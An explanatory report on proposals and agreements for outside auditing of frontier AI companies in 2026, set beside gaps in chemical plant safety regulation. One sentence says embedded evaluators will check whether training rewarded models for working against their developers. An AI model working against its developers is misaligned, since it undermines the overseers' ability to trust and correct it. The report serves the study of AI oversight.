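Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors examine leading AI companies as a whole, including their security and how they make decisions, since a model can do harm without ever going on sale. The proposal has four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company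 only at level 4, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

Audit findings would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, much as a safety case does when one of its voiding conditions is met. This matters for AI because a company may change a model within weeks of an audit.

Brundage and colleagues also propose measures to keep auditors honest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and another body would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

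In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised something close to this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to do the same.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months, which provides more than 20 times the working days that three investigators had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The six will check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally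 confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that they fall short of the access Altman promised.

### The state of regulation in late 2026

OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that the companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, but Illinois has gone further with an audit law. The value of any such law depends on how much auditors can see and who chooses them.

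A more recent proposal from OpenAI would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. It leaves open who would enforce this. The levels would depend partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator would need its own way to measure how well models predict text, or a company could avoid a review by reporting a lower score.

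Chemical plants have had binding rules for decades, but they also have gaps. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) strengthened its accident prevention rule in 2024. The revised rule required, among other things, outside audits at plants that had already had an accident and assessments of safer alternatives at some refineries and chemical works. Companies had until 2027 to meet most of the new requirements, but in March 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the rule.

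The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has been asking the EPA and OSHA since 2002 to regulate reactive chemicals more fully. It repeated the request in May 2026, in its final report on the Givaudan explosion, according to Chemical Processing. The Board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot require companies or other agencies to follow them.

The Board's future is uncertain. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to close it. Congress had rejected five such requests since 2017. Safety+Health reports that the Board had $14 million for fiscal year 2026, about a third of the damage at Givaudan, and that a House subcommittee approved $8.2 million for 2027. A stopgap law funds federal agencies until December 11, 2026, at the latest, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). In mid-November Congress was still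 negotiating the rest of the year's spending, and Democrats had just won majorities in both houses (Steptoe's *The Topline*, 2026).
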